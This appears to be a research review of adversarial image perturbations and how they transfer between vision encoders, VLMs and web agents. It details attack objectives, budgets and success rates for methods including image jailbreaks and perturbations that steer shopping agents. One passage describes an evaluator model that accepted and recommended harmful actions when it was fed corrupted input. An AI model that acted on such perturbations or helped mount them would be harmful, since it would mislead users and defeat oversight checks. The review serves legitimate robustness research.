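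*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a more detailed explanation. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. If three features are spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, activating one by 1 changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. An attack can exploit this interference. How features occur together in the training data influences how a network arranges them, so networks trained on similar data may have similar interference. In artificial settings, transfer rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the models' feature arrangements became more alike.

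However, fragile features may not be common to all vision models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that such features were useful to ordinary classifiers but much less useful under other training methods. These included contrastive learning, which trains a network to match related items as CLIP does, and masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture. If that holds for large encoders, attacks should transfer better between CLIP and SigLIP, which both learn from captioned images, than from either to DINOv2.

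### What each account predicts

The shared-weights account attributes transfer to the reuse of one set of weights. The similar-features account attributes it to what networks learn from similar data and training methods. Their predictions differ according to how the target's encoder relates to the surrogate:

| Target's encoder | Shared-weights account | Similar-features account |
|---|---|---|
| Same frozen weights | High transfer | High transfer |
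| Fine-tuned from the same checkpoint | High at first, falling as the weights change | High unless training changes which features the encoder relies on |
| Same recipe, different random start | Low transfer | Nearly as high as for the same weights |
| Different data or objective | Low transfer | Lower, depending on how many fragile features overlap |

Both accounts predict that attacks will succeed against the same frozen encoder, so those successes cannot distinguish the accounts, but the comparison in the third row can. Suppose an attack fools 80 per cent of systems that have the surrogate's own weights and 70 per cent of otherwise identical systems whose encoders were trained with the same recipe from a new random start. Only the extra 10 percentage points would be due to shared weights. These predictions are about success rates rather than individual images. *With Great Backbones Comes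 Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a finding by Katzir and Elovici (2021) that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial image will fool an unseen model.

The thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) is one source of evidence that shared weights help attacks transfer. It tested attacks computed using only the target's published feature extractor. These attacks transferred well regardless of how the developer had tuned the target, its dataset, or the depth of its classifier. They also did much better than a strong attack that could query the target repeatedly. This shows that knowing the encoder is valuable to an attacker, but an encoder trained separately with the same recipe might have worked nearly as well.

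*Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that targeted attacks transferred notably better between VLMs with similar vision encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and that transfer success varied widely between other VLMs. However, InstructBLIP is built on BLIP-2, so the two models also share other components.

Transfer between unmatched encoders is often substantial too. *Grounding-Driven Attack* computed its perturbations on CLIP. They spoiled 55 per cent of captions from LLaVA, compared with 39 per cent from Qwen2.5-VL and 41 per cent from InternVL3, which have their own encoders. A mixture of the two causes would produce this pattern. Differences between the language models might also produce it, since LLaVA is older and may be easier to disrupt.

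The gap between matched and unmatched encoders also depends on the strength of the attack. Yu and colleagues tested several attacks that alter both an image and its caption, using a CLIP transformer as the surrogate, and counted how often the correct caption no longer ranked first in a search. Their own method and an earlier one, SGA, both succeeded every time on the surrogate, but on ALBEF SGA succeeded 23 per cent of the time and theirs 62 per cent. The gap fell from 77 points to 38 with no change to either model, so an experiment with a weak attack could exaggerate the importance of sharing an encoder.

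If shared weights are the main cause of transfer, a developer could avoid much of the risk by training a fresh encoder with the published SigLIP recipe. If similar features are the main cause, the fresh encoder would fail on many of the same images, and the developer would need different training data or a different objective. The main cause also determines whether the strictest or the loosest of the earlier counts of effective encoders better measures concentration.

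## Experiments that degrade many image models with one perturbation

Hu and colleagues attack downstream models with a method called Patch Representation Misalignment, which needs only a public CLIP encoder and lowers the similarity between the patch features of a clean image and those of its altered copy. An encoder processes an image in successive layers, and each layer outputs one vector per patch. The attack compares the two images at every layer and adds up the results:

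L = Σ_l Σ_p cos(f_{l,p}, f′_{l,p})

Here f_{l,p} and f′_{l,p} are the vectors for patch p at layer l in the clean and altered images, respectively, and cos is cosine similarity. Making L smaller turns every patch's vector away from its original direction. Two identical images of 224 by 224 pixels would give L = 2,364 in the smaller of the two encoders tested, because each of its 12 layers outputs 196 patch vectors and one summary vector for the whole image. Hu and colleagues changed the vectors' directions rather than their lengths because CLIP's training compares images and captions by the direction of their vectors.

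The attack ran for 250 steps and could change each pixel by at most 8/255. During these steps, they resized the image at random to between 75 and 125 per cent of its original size, so that the perturbation would not depend on one resolution. They ran the attack on two public encoders, the transformer ViT-B/16 and a larger convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L. They then tested the altered images on more than 20 downstream models, counting versions with different encoders separately. The models' four tasks were labelling every pixel of an image, locating objects, writing captions and answering questions.

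With the ViT-B/16 surrogate, the score of SAN, a pixel-labelling model, fell from 54.07 to 6.13 out of 100. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. An attack that used SAN's own training error lowered the score to 7.12, so knowing the complete model gave the attacker no advantage here. LLaVA's accuracy at answering questions fell less, from 54.1 to 37.6 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that models often guess answers from the wording of the question and so depend less on the image.

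The choice of attack mattered as much as access to the encoder. An older method that maximises the distance between clean and altered features barely changed LLaVA's accuracy, leaving it at 52.6 per cent, when adapted to the same CLIP encoder. A weak attack on a shared encoder may therefore be a poor measure of how vulnerable the downstream models are.

Some models also made similar mistakes. On one altered photograph of a dog, most of them wrongly detected a person, and OpenFlamingo described a dog with a human head. Similar errors would be worse than unrelated ones for a system that accepts the majority answer from several models. The evidence is only a handful of examples, though, and people are the most common category in the detectors' training data, so detectors may tend to report a person when they make mistakes.

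### When a different encoder makes a better surrogate

If shared weights explained the whole effect, the surrogate that matched a target's encoder should always have done the most harm. It often did, but not always:

| Downstream model and task | Its encoder | Clean score | Attack from ViT-B/16 | Attack from ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, pixel labelling | ViT-B | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| ZSSeg baseline, pixel labelling | ViT-B | 46.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
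| FC-CLIP, pixel labelling | ConvNeXt-L | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| Detic, object detection (familiar classes) | ViT-B/16 | 51.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA, question answering | ViT-L/14 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |
| CapDec, captioning | ResNet-50×4 | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |

Perturbations made with the convolutional surrogate, ConvNeXt-L, did more harm than those made with the transformer to ZSSeg, to another pixel-labelling model, ZegFormer, and to all five object detectors with a ViT-B/16 encoder. Hu and colleagues infer that encoders with different architectures rely on many of the same fragile features, which is the similar-features account. But ConvNeXt-L is also the larger network, so it may just be a better surrogate for some tasks.

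"Matching" encoders in this experiment share an architecture but not necessarily weights. Hu and colleagues list their ViT-B/16 surrogate as trained on LAION, an open collection of captioned images, while OpenAI trained its own ViT-B/16 on a separate collection. A downstream model built on OpenAI's version would share the surrogate's architecture but none of its weights. SAN's collapse is therefore good evidence that an outsider can attack a downstream model with a public CLIP encoder, but weaker evidence that identical weights made this possible.

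The surrogate's training affected how well the attack worked. Hu and colleagues repeated the attack using a ViT-B encoder trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories as the surrogate. This lowered the score of CAT-Seg, another pixel-labelling model, from 46.2 to 24.4, whereas the attack with a CLIP surrogate lowered it to 4.2. The two surrogates had the same architecture, so the difference could come from CLIP's training objective, its much larger dataset, or both.

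### One perturbation per image or one for all images

Hu and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each test image, so "one perturbation" here means one altered photograph that many models can misread. Attacking 5,000 captioning images this way takes 1.25 million optimisation steps.

A perturbation made for one image is enough for an attacker who chooses the image. Someone who posts a picture on a popular web page can alter it in advance, and every web agent that opens the page will receive the same file. An attacker who wants to disrupt pictures that other people will take later needs a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many different images. Unlike a perturbation made for one image, others could copy it and apply it to new images without running the optimisation again. It is also harder to compute, because the same pattern has to work on photographs of dogs,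 street scenes and printed text.

### Attacks on the encoder alone

Mei and colleagues also computed a separate perturbation for each image, but they attacked three VLMs (OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5) through the encoder all three contain, CLIP's ViT-L/14. Their method, VEAttack, lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered patch features at the encoder's output. They took 100 steps per image, limited the perturbation to 2/255 or 4/255, and tested the attacks on 500 images.

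With a perturbation limit of 4/255, half that of Hu and colleagues, the average captioning score across the three VLMs fell from 104.8 to 5.8. The score, CIDEr, measures a caption's similarity to captions that people wrote, and it can exceed 100. The larger LLaVA scored 6.5, no better than the smaller one's 7.1. Average accuracy fell from 33.3 to 8.1 per cent on questions about text in images and from 66.2 to 36.3 per cent on more general questions.

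Because the attack involves only the encoder, one altered image can degrade both captioning and question answering. The attack also takes fairly little compute. For the smaller LLaVA model, attacking an entire standard captioning dataset took 8.5 hours on one graphics processor. A stronger attack that used the complete model would have lowered the captioning score to 3.1 instead of 7.1, but would have taken an estimated 41.9 hours.

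Like Hu and colleagues, Mei and colleagues found that question answering degraded less than captioning. They measured attention weights, which describe how much the language model draws on each part of its input. On average, the model gave the image a weight of 0.10 and the instruction 0.35 when writing captions, compared with 0.08 and 0.47 when answering questions. This is consistent with question answering depending less on the image, although attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

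Mei and colleagues also tested whether perturbations computed on one encoder would work on systems with another. Their surrogates were ordinary CLIP and two versions that other researchers had hardened by training them on attacked images, TeCoA and FARE. The table gives captioning scores, so a lower number means a more successful attack:

| Encoder used to compute the attack | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
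|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

The limit was 8/255 for the three versions of LLaVA and 16/255 for the other models. Perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP ruined LLaVA with that encoder but had almost no effect on LLaVA with either hardened version. (The score of 92.2, slightly above the clean score, may reflect a difference in test images, since Mei and colleagues measured the clean scores on the full dataset.)

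Attacks computed on the hardened encoders did less damage to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP but transferred much better to other models. Mei and colleagues attribute this to how far the attacks shift an image's features. A small disturbance is not enough to change a hardened encoder's output, so the optimisation has to find perturbations that shift the features more, and these also shift the features of ordinary CLIP. A perturbation computed on ordinary CLIP hardly shifts FARE's features.

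In one case in the table, a different encoder was a better surrogate than the matching one. LLaVA with FARE scored 48.6 under attacks computed on FARE and 25.1 under attacks computed on TeCoA. An attacker who knows which encoder a product contains might therefore do better by computing the attack on a different one.

Qwen-VL has a larger CLIP-type encoder, CLIP-bigG. The attack computed on ordinary CLIP lowered Qwen-VL's score by only 5 per cent, even though the limit was twice as high as for LLaVA. The attack computed on FARE lowered it by 27 per cent. Mei and colleagues' evidence that attacks transfer to encoders outside the surrogate's own family therefore depends mostly on hardened surrogates such as FARE.

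Attacks on the encoder alone also work on newer VLMs. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. The encoders contain 1.6 to 18 per cent of these models' weights, so attacking the encoder takes much less computation than attacking the full model. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they ran 50 optimisation steps to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value. A separate language model then judged whether the meaning of the VLM's one-sentence description had changed.

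At the smallest limit, 0.05 of the brightness range, the untargeted attack succeeded on 93.0 per cent of images with Phi-3.5-Vision and 99.8 per cent with FastVLM. This limit, about 13/255, allowed larger perturbations than those of Hu and colleagues or Mei and colleagues. Raising it to 0.20, or 51/255, increased the success rates only slightly. The judge may also have counted some harmless changes in wording as successes.

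A targeted version, which tried to make the VLM describe a different, randomly chosen photograph, did much worse. Its success rate ranged from 1.6 per cent on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47 per cent on Granite-Vision, whereas the untargeted version disrupted all four encoders about equally easily.

Zini and colleagues write that an attacker could prepare images on a public model and use them against any system with the same encoder. Their main results show that four encoders are fragile, but not that one attack can disable several systems, because they attacked each model through its own encoder. They also note that the 3-billion-weight and 72-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-VL share an encoder. Trying images computed on the small version against the large one would directly test the claim.

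### One perturbation for every image

In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) computed a single perturbation for many images and asked which part of the encoder it should disturb. In a transformer, an attention layer updates each image patch's vector using the other patches. It calculates a "query" for the patch and a "key" for every patch, then sets attention weights according to how well the query matches each key. It then adds up the patches' "value" vectors in proportion to those weights. The values therefore carry the visual information, while the queries and keys determine how much each patch contributes to the update.

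For each of these parts, Kim and colleagues optimised a universal perturbation to change it as much as possible in the early, middle, late or all layers. They then measured how far the language model's internal state moved just before it began to answer. In LLaVA-1.5, disturbing the values in the middle layers reduced the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked states to 0.410. Disturbing the values in all layers barely changed that state, leaving the similarity at 0.977. In a classification test, the middle-layer attack succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 per cent for the all-layer attack. Their final attack, called VEV-UAP, targets the middle-layer values.

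Hu and colleagues had found the opposite, that attacking all layers worked best. One possible reason is that they optimised a new perturbation for each image, which can satisfy many objectives at once, whereas a universal perturbation has to compromise between images as well as layers. The methods also differ in that Hu and colleagues disturbed the output of each layer, while Kim and colleagues disturbed components inside it.

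The weak point was less distinct in other models. In InstructBLIP, a VLM with the EVA-CLIP encoder, disturbing the middle-layer queries succeeded 92.3 per cent of the time, almost as often as disturbing the values (93.7 per cent). In Qwen2.5-VL, attacks on six of the 16 combinations of component and layers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The middle-layer values were the best target in all three models, but protecting only those would leave a model vulnerable to other attacks.

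Kim and colleagues report that a single VEV-UAP perturbation also works on other VLMs that share the encoder but have a different language model. This is close to the common-mode failure that a shared encoder might cause, because one perturbation would degrade several separately developed systems on images that the attacker has not seen. The attacker would still need access to those images to add the perturbation.

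### One perturbation from many encoders

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) assembled pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP-type encoders to use as surrogates. They searched for one universal perturbation, limited to 12/255, that would lower the similarity between clean and altered images in as many of these encoders as possible. The smallest pool contained four encoders from each of two convolutional and two transformer architectures.

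Running every encoder at every step would be expensive, so the method selects only a few: four from the pool of 16, eight from the pool of 32, and 16 from the pool of 64. It gives each encoder i a score and selects the highest:

score_i = R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

R_i is a running average of how similar the clean and altered features still are in encoder i, so it is high for encoders that the perturbation has not yet disrupted. The second term favours encoders that the method has rarely selected: n is the total number of selections so far, and n_i is the number for encoder i. If n is 100, an encoder with R = 0.3 and 40 selections scores 0.3 + 0.48 = 0.78. An encoder with R = 0.2 and five selections scores 0.2 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the method selects it before the other. Huang and colleagues report that the choice of selection rule was not the main reason for the attack's success.

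They tested the perturbation on CLIP encoders (classification and matching images with captions) and on VLMs (captioning and question answering). They report that it transferred across datasets, models and tasks, and that it transferred better with a larger pool.

Shared weights alone do not easily explain why a larger pool helps. Encoders with different architectures cannot be copies of one another, so a perturbation that disrupts many of them must exploit something else they have in common, such as similar training data or objectives. But a larger pool is also more likely to include an encoder closely related to the target's, which could still explain an attack's success when the target VLM's own encoder is not in the pool.

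This result means that keeping a product's encoder secret offers less protection. An attacker does not need to identify the encoder if a perturbation made using a varied pool of encoders works on most CLIP-type encoders. It also suggests that switching from one CLIP-type encoder to another would not be a dependable safeguard.

### Universal perturbations for several images at once

A web agent may receive a page with ten pictures, of which an advertiser controls one or two. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) designed universal perturbations for this situation. They computed the perturbations on Mantis-CLIP, a VLM that accepts several images, using 17,000 training examples and a limit of 12/255. Two perturbations, each added to a different image, worked much better than one, but adding more brought little further gain.

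LAMP optimises the perturbations through the whole model rather than the encoder alone. It lowers the probability of the correct answer and pushes the language model's internal states and attention weights away from their normal values. Ishmam and colleagues also add a "contagious" term that draws attention from the unaltered images and the text toward the altered images, which can then interfere with how the model interprets the rest of its input.

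The attack was computed on Mantis-CLIP and succeeded there 71.9 per cent of the time, averaged over five sets of questions. It did as well or better on the other six models tested, with success rates from 71.9 per cent on Mantis-SigLIP to 79.9 per cent on Qwen-VL-Chat.

These rates overstate the damage because any incorrect answer counts as a success, presumably including answers the model would get wrong without an attack. If no attack improves a model's answers, its error rate without an attack is no higher than roughly the success rate of the weakest rival attack. That rate averaged about 44 per cent for Mantis-CLIP, so LAMP added at least 28 percentage points. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 27 points for Mantis-SigLIP.

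These two models are a useful comparison because they come from the same developers and are named for their different encoders, CLIP and SigLIP. Changing the encoder made almost no difference to LAMP. Ishmam and colleagues say that their method works across vision encoders because it targets the language model, and that most open VLMs have similar language models. If they are right, the common weakness in this experiment lies after the encoder. But in the SigLIP model, the perturbed pixels can affect the language model only through SigLIP, so a pattern optimised through CLIP must also have changed SigLIP's features in a harmful way.

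Some of the paper's numbers should be treated with caution. It lists identical scores for two rival attacks on Mantis-CLIP across all five question sets. It also gives two success rates, 70.3 and 61.1 per cent, for LAMP without the contagious term on the same benchmark, compared with 73.4 per cent for the full method. In captioning and ordinary question answering on three VLMs, LAMP succeeded between 73 and 81 per cent of the time, and X-Transfer between 23 and 32 per cent. That comparison comes from LAMP's developers, and an independent test might produce a smaller gap.

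### How far the encoder explains the failures

VEAttack gives the clearest evidence that displacing an encoder's features is enough to make a complete VLM fail. The attacker optimised only the output of CLIP's encoder, yet OpenFlamingo and both sizes of LLaVA could no longer write useful captions. Replacing CLIP with FARE in LLaVA removed almost all the harm from the same kind of attack, so whether LLaVA failed under an ordinary CLIP perturbation depended on the encoder's weights. But FARE is much harder to disrupt than CLIP, so this result does not show that systems fail together because they reuse an encoder.

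An experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of an encoder's original training from that of its current task. They used three versions of ConvNeXt-L as surrogates to craft attacks on FC-CLIP, a pixel-labelling model with a frozen ConvNeXt-L encoder. FC-CLIP scored 63.2 with no attack. Attacks made with a version trained on captioned images, as CLIP is, reduced the score to 0.6. Attacks made with a version trained only to classify ImageNet photographs reduced it to 40.4, and those made with the captioned-image version after further training on ImageNet reduced it to 1.6.

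Further training on ImageNet therefore preserved nearly all of the surrogate's effectiveness. Both ImageNet versions finished training on the same type of task, but the one first trained on captioned images did far more harm as a surrogate. This suggests that a fine-tuned encoder can remain a good surrogate for relatives of the original.

Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, because the surrogate's pretraining also mattered for CAT-Seg, whose ViT-B encoder cannot have inherited weights from a ConvNeXt. CAT-Seg's score fell from 46.2 with no attack to 23.3 with the captioned-image surrogate, 35.7 with the ImageNet surrogate and 21.3 with the surrogate that had both kinds of training. Learning from captioned images evidently improved transfer even without shared weights. The much larger effect on FC-CLIP may combine this benefit with that of shared weights, but the experiment can't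 separate the two.

Random resizing during the attack's optimisation further complicates the comparison, because it can make an attack that looked specific to one model effective on another. Without resizing, the ConvNeXt-L attack reduced FC-CLIP's score to zero but lowered the score of SED, a different pixel-labelling model with the same encoder architecture, only from 49.6 to 35.4. With resizing, the attack was effective on both models, and SED's score fell to 5.7. SED might have resisted the first attack better because its encoder has different weights or because it prepares images differently.

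Comparisons between studies have the same problem. Hu and colleagues' attack, built on ViT-B/16, lowered LLaVA's captioning score by 47 per cent. Mei and colleagues' attack, built on CLIP, lowered Qwen-VL's by 5 per cent, although its limit on pixel changes was twice as high. In both cases the target's CLIP or CLIP-type encoder was larger than the surrogate. The experiments differ in surrogate, method, target encoder, projector and language model, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

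## Experiments that try to dictate what other models say or do

Making several models produce the same chosen output is harder than making them all err, because the layers after the encoder must map the altered features to that output in every model.

Suppose an encoder outputs two features. The first rises when a picture contains a dog, and the second stays near zero for every ordinary photograph. Two developers build VLMs on this encoder. Training teaches both models to say "dog" when the first feature is high. Neither model learns how to respond when the second is high, so their responses to it depend on accidents such as the random starting weights of their projectors.

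An attacker who raises the first feature can make both models report a dog that isn't there. Optimising a picture through one complete model may instead produce a large second feature, which makes that model output the chosen words but may not have the same effect on the other model.

### Image jailbreaks on more than 40 models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2025) tested whether an image jailbreak computed on some VLMs would work on others. The researchers used more than 40 open VLMs, mostly from the Prismatic suite, including 18 new ones. Most paired a vision encoder (CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP combined with DINOv2) with a language model from one of several families. The researchers could therefore compare pairs of models that shared an encoder, a language model, both or neither.

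They optimised each image to make a model give compliant answers to a whole set of harmful requests, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. They measured the probability the model assigned to the compliant answers, and had a separate language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how harmful and useful the model's actual answers were.

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 of the VLMs one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was computed on within about 500 optimisation steps, but none transferred to any other model. This held even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and regardless of whether the language model had received safety training.

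They then computed one image for each of three ensembles of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

This is good evidence that sharing an encoder is not enough for an image jailbreak to transfer, but weaker evidence that the encoder is irrelevant. Transfer was close to zero in every condition, so the comparison could not show whether a matching encoder helps an attack that transfers at least sometimes.

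### Partial success between near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues next tried an easier case, using four VLMs that started from the same CLIP encoder, language model and random projector weights, and differed only in whether their developers had added further training data. An image computed on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the attacked model.

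Successive checkpoints of a single model gave a similar result. An image computed after one pass through the training data worked partially on checkpoints saved soon afterwards, but the effect faded with further training. After three passes, the score was about 40 per cent, not far above the roughly 30 per cent without an attack.

A third comparison is more relevant to shared encoders. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Neither method changes the encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues built one VLM each way from identical starting weights, and the jailbreak did not transfer from one to the other at all. The second model presumably received the same displaced features as the first, so the difference in their responses must have arisen after the encoder.

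Attacks did transfer strongly when the surrogates were a larger ensemble of models nearly identical to the target. With eight surrogates, the harmfulness score came close to its maximum, except when the target was the model with the separately trained projector. This kind of attack may pose a greater risk to products lightly fine-tuned from one complete VLM, such as Gemma 3, than to products that share only a SigLIP encoder.

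Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is the projector, which *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* later examined in the experiments described above. The other is that images give the attacker too much freedom. A 512-by-512 image has roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible versions, compared with about 10 to the power of 100 for a typical text attack. The optimisation can then find an image that works on eight models at once but not on a ninth.

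*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* describes text jailbreaks computed on two Prismatic VLMs at a time and tested on 14 others. Their success on the unseen models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so the models were not simply good at refusing. There was some sign that the jailbreaks transferred better where the language model matched. The paper also notes that Rando and colleagues (2024) independently failed to transfer image jailbreaks, including between versions of Chameleon. Chameleon combines images and text from the start rather than through a projector, so a projector can't be the only obstacle to transfer.

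### Chosen captions from ensembles of encoders

Attacks that aim for a false description have done much better. *VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, CVPR 2026) altered pictures by at most 16/255 to make VLMs describe something else, such as a cockatoo instead of a zebra. It used eight public encoders as surrogates, six CLIP-type encoders and two versions of SigLIP, and pushed each altered picture's features toward those of real pictures of the target.

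The attack succeeded on average 94.2 per cent of the time on seven open VLMs and 83.1 per cent on three closed ones (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini). The rate on GPT-4o was 95.6 per cent. The attack averaged 75.3 per cent in a further test on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Six of the seven open targets were versions of InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have their own encoders. The surrogates included none of those encoders, yet the attack succeeded between 90 and 97 per cent of the time on each of the six. A targeted attack can therefore work without the target's own encoder if the attacker has a varied set of others. Even with only four surrogates, the attack succeeded an average of 87.6 per cent of the time on the open models.

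The researchers also measured how similarly the surrogate encoders represent images. For each encoder, they found the ten directions along which its features varied most across 1,000 pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two encoders was 0.60 for these main directions, 0.12 for the ten directions with the least variation, and 0.01 for random ones. However, one encoder's main directions accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation in another. The encoders seem to represent broad distinctions between pictures similarly, but details much less so, and the attack works by concentrating on the broad distinctions.

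The test of success was fairly lenient. A language model judged whether each caption leaned toward the original subject or the target, and it could not answer "neither". An attack counted only if the judge chose the target in both orderings of the two options. The judge's instructions include an example in which the options are a zebra and a cockatoo, and the caption describes a large black-and-white bird with a hooked beak. A caption that blends the two subjects can therefore count as a success even if it never names a cockatoo.

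Other research has found similar results, though the margins differ. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements over an earlier attack, M-Attack, on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It gives a keyword-matching rate as well as a general success rate, which helps distinguish a caption that contains the intended content from one that only comes close to it.

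*ADVEDM* (2025) describes an attack meant for VLMs that control robots and other physical systems. It aims at chosen objects in a scene rather than the subject of the whole picture. Its two versions used three CLIP encoders and one SigLIP encoder as surrogates. Against closed commercial models, they were about 20 and 30 per cent less successful than attacks that had partial access to the target.

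Yang, Wang and colleagues (AAAI 2026) report in *Multi-Faceted Attack* that adversarial images optimised for one vision encoder transferred broadly to unseen VLMs.

### Web agents on VisualWebArena

An attacker gains from fooling a web agent's vision only if the agent acts on the mistake. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, using 200 tasks on VisualWebArena, a set of self-contained shopping, classified-advertising and forum sites for testing agents. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site who could alter one picture, by at most 16/256, and that picture took up less than 5 per cent of the screenshot. The attacker sought a specific result, such as the agent adding a certain product to the basket, and a script checked whether it had happened.

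Wu and colleagues attacked agents based on GPT-4o, whose weights and encoder they could not inspect. They used four CLIP encoders as surrogates and altered each picture to bring its features closer to those of a chosen phrase. When agents first had GPT-4o caption each picture, the attack corrupted 38 per cent of the captions and achieved the attacker's goal in 19 per cent of tasks. It achieved the goal in 10 per cent of tasks when agents worked from the screenshot alone.

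A separate test suggests that the rates were low because the altered picture filled little of the screenshot and other text described it. When the picture was 128 pixels wide in a 2,048-pixel screenshot, the attack succeeded 29 per cent of the time without such text and 13 per cent with it. For a 256-pixel picture in a 512-pixel screenshot, the rates were 55 and 38 per cent. An agent on a phone, where one picture fills more of the screen, may therefore be easier to attack than one on a desktop computer.

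Many agents also use a small open model to caption images, and separate products might share this component too. When Wu and colleagues computed the attack directly on this captioner, 92 per cent of the captions contained the attacker's content. How often the agent then carried out the attacker's goal depended on the language model that received the captions. The agent based on GPT-4o did so in 31 per cent of tasks, and the one based on GPT-4V, an older model, in 67 per cent.

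The captioner experiments also include a small common-mode failure inside a single agent. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator, a model that reviews the agent's work and can ask for a second attempt. Without the evaluator, the attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Success fell to 25 per cent when the evaluator received a clean caption, but rose to 36 per cent when it received the same corrupted caption as the agent, because it accepted more of the harmful actions and sometimes recommended them itself.

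### Later attacks on shopping agents

In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) used 19 CLIP encoders and a smaller perturbation limit of 8/255. Their attempts to change what a model saw in a picture, for example from an apple to an orange, succeeded 70 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 65.8 per cent on GPT-4o. They attribute this to VLMs' image encoders having similar architectures and training data, which is the similar-features account rather than the shared-weights one.

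Jiang and colleagues then tried to make agents prefer one item on a page, such as one of eight films that all fitted the user's request. They altered the item's picture and rewrote its description, and report that the combination beat earlier attacks on agents based on GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large. But the description can sway an agent by itself, and they refined it using the target agent's responses, so the combined result does not measure transfer through the picture alone.

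Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, offer a clearer comparison between one surrogate and several. They gave models 200 simulated shopping pages, each with a cheap item and an expensive one, and told them to respect a price constraint. The table shows how often each closed model chose the expensive item, in per cent:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
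| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Visible "Best Deal" label | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| Picture computed on Qwen-VL | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Picture computed on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

A perturbation computed on one VLM was less effective than a plain sales label, but computing it on a second VLM as well tripled its success. These tests required only one click, not a complete purchase, and the attacker knew the page layout in advance, which an ordinary seller uploading a product photograph often would not.

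Qian and Kang also tested the attack on different vision encoders. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time with CLIP, 52 per cent with EVA-CLIP, 45 per cent with SigLIP and 39 per cent with InternViT. A shared-encoder vulnerability would produce this pattern, although the attack still transferred substantially between different encoders.

The researchers call the test preliminary, and it is hard to interpret. They label the 82 per cent figure as CLIP's ViT-L/14, but it is the same as their result for an agent based on Qwen-VL-Chat, and the Qwen-VL models have a larger CLIP-type encoder. The comparison may therefore involve differences besides the encoder.

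Qian and Kang added a step that verified the price before the agent acted. This cut the attack's success rate on the Qwen-VL-Chat agent from 82 to 12 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 96 to 88 per cent. Unlike the evaluator that received a corrupted caption, this check used evidence separate from the model's overall impression of the page.

Attacks can also target agents that control a computer. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes altered regions of a screen, for example in a desktop wallpaper, that can make these agents carry out harmful actions. The same region worked across different user requests and screen layouts, and on more than one agent. But Jiang and colleagues classify the attack as white-box, so these results may not show that it would work on an unseen agent.

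*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) uses three CLIP encoders to attack the long-term memory of agents that store images. They were chosen because many memory systems use encoders trained with a similar objective. A successful attack could still affect an agent after it leaves the page that carried the image, since it may retrieve the stored image in a later task.

### Why the results differ

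The first difference between the attacks is their goal. *VCP-Attack* moves an image's features toward those of a real subject that every competent VLM has learned to describe. The language model then processes these misleading features normally. No ordinary photograph means "comply with harmful requests", so Schaeffer and colleagues' optimisation had to find features that happened to produce that behaviour in the attacked models. In the two-feature example, the caption attack uses the dog feature and the jailbreak probably depends on the other feature.

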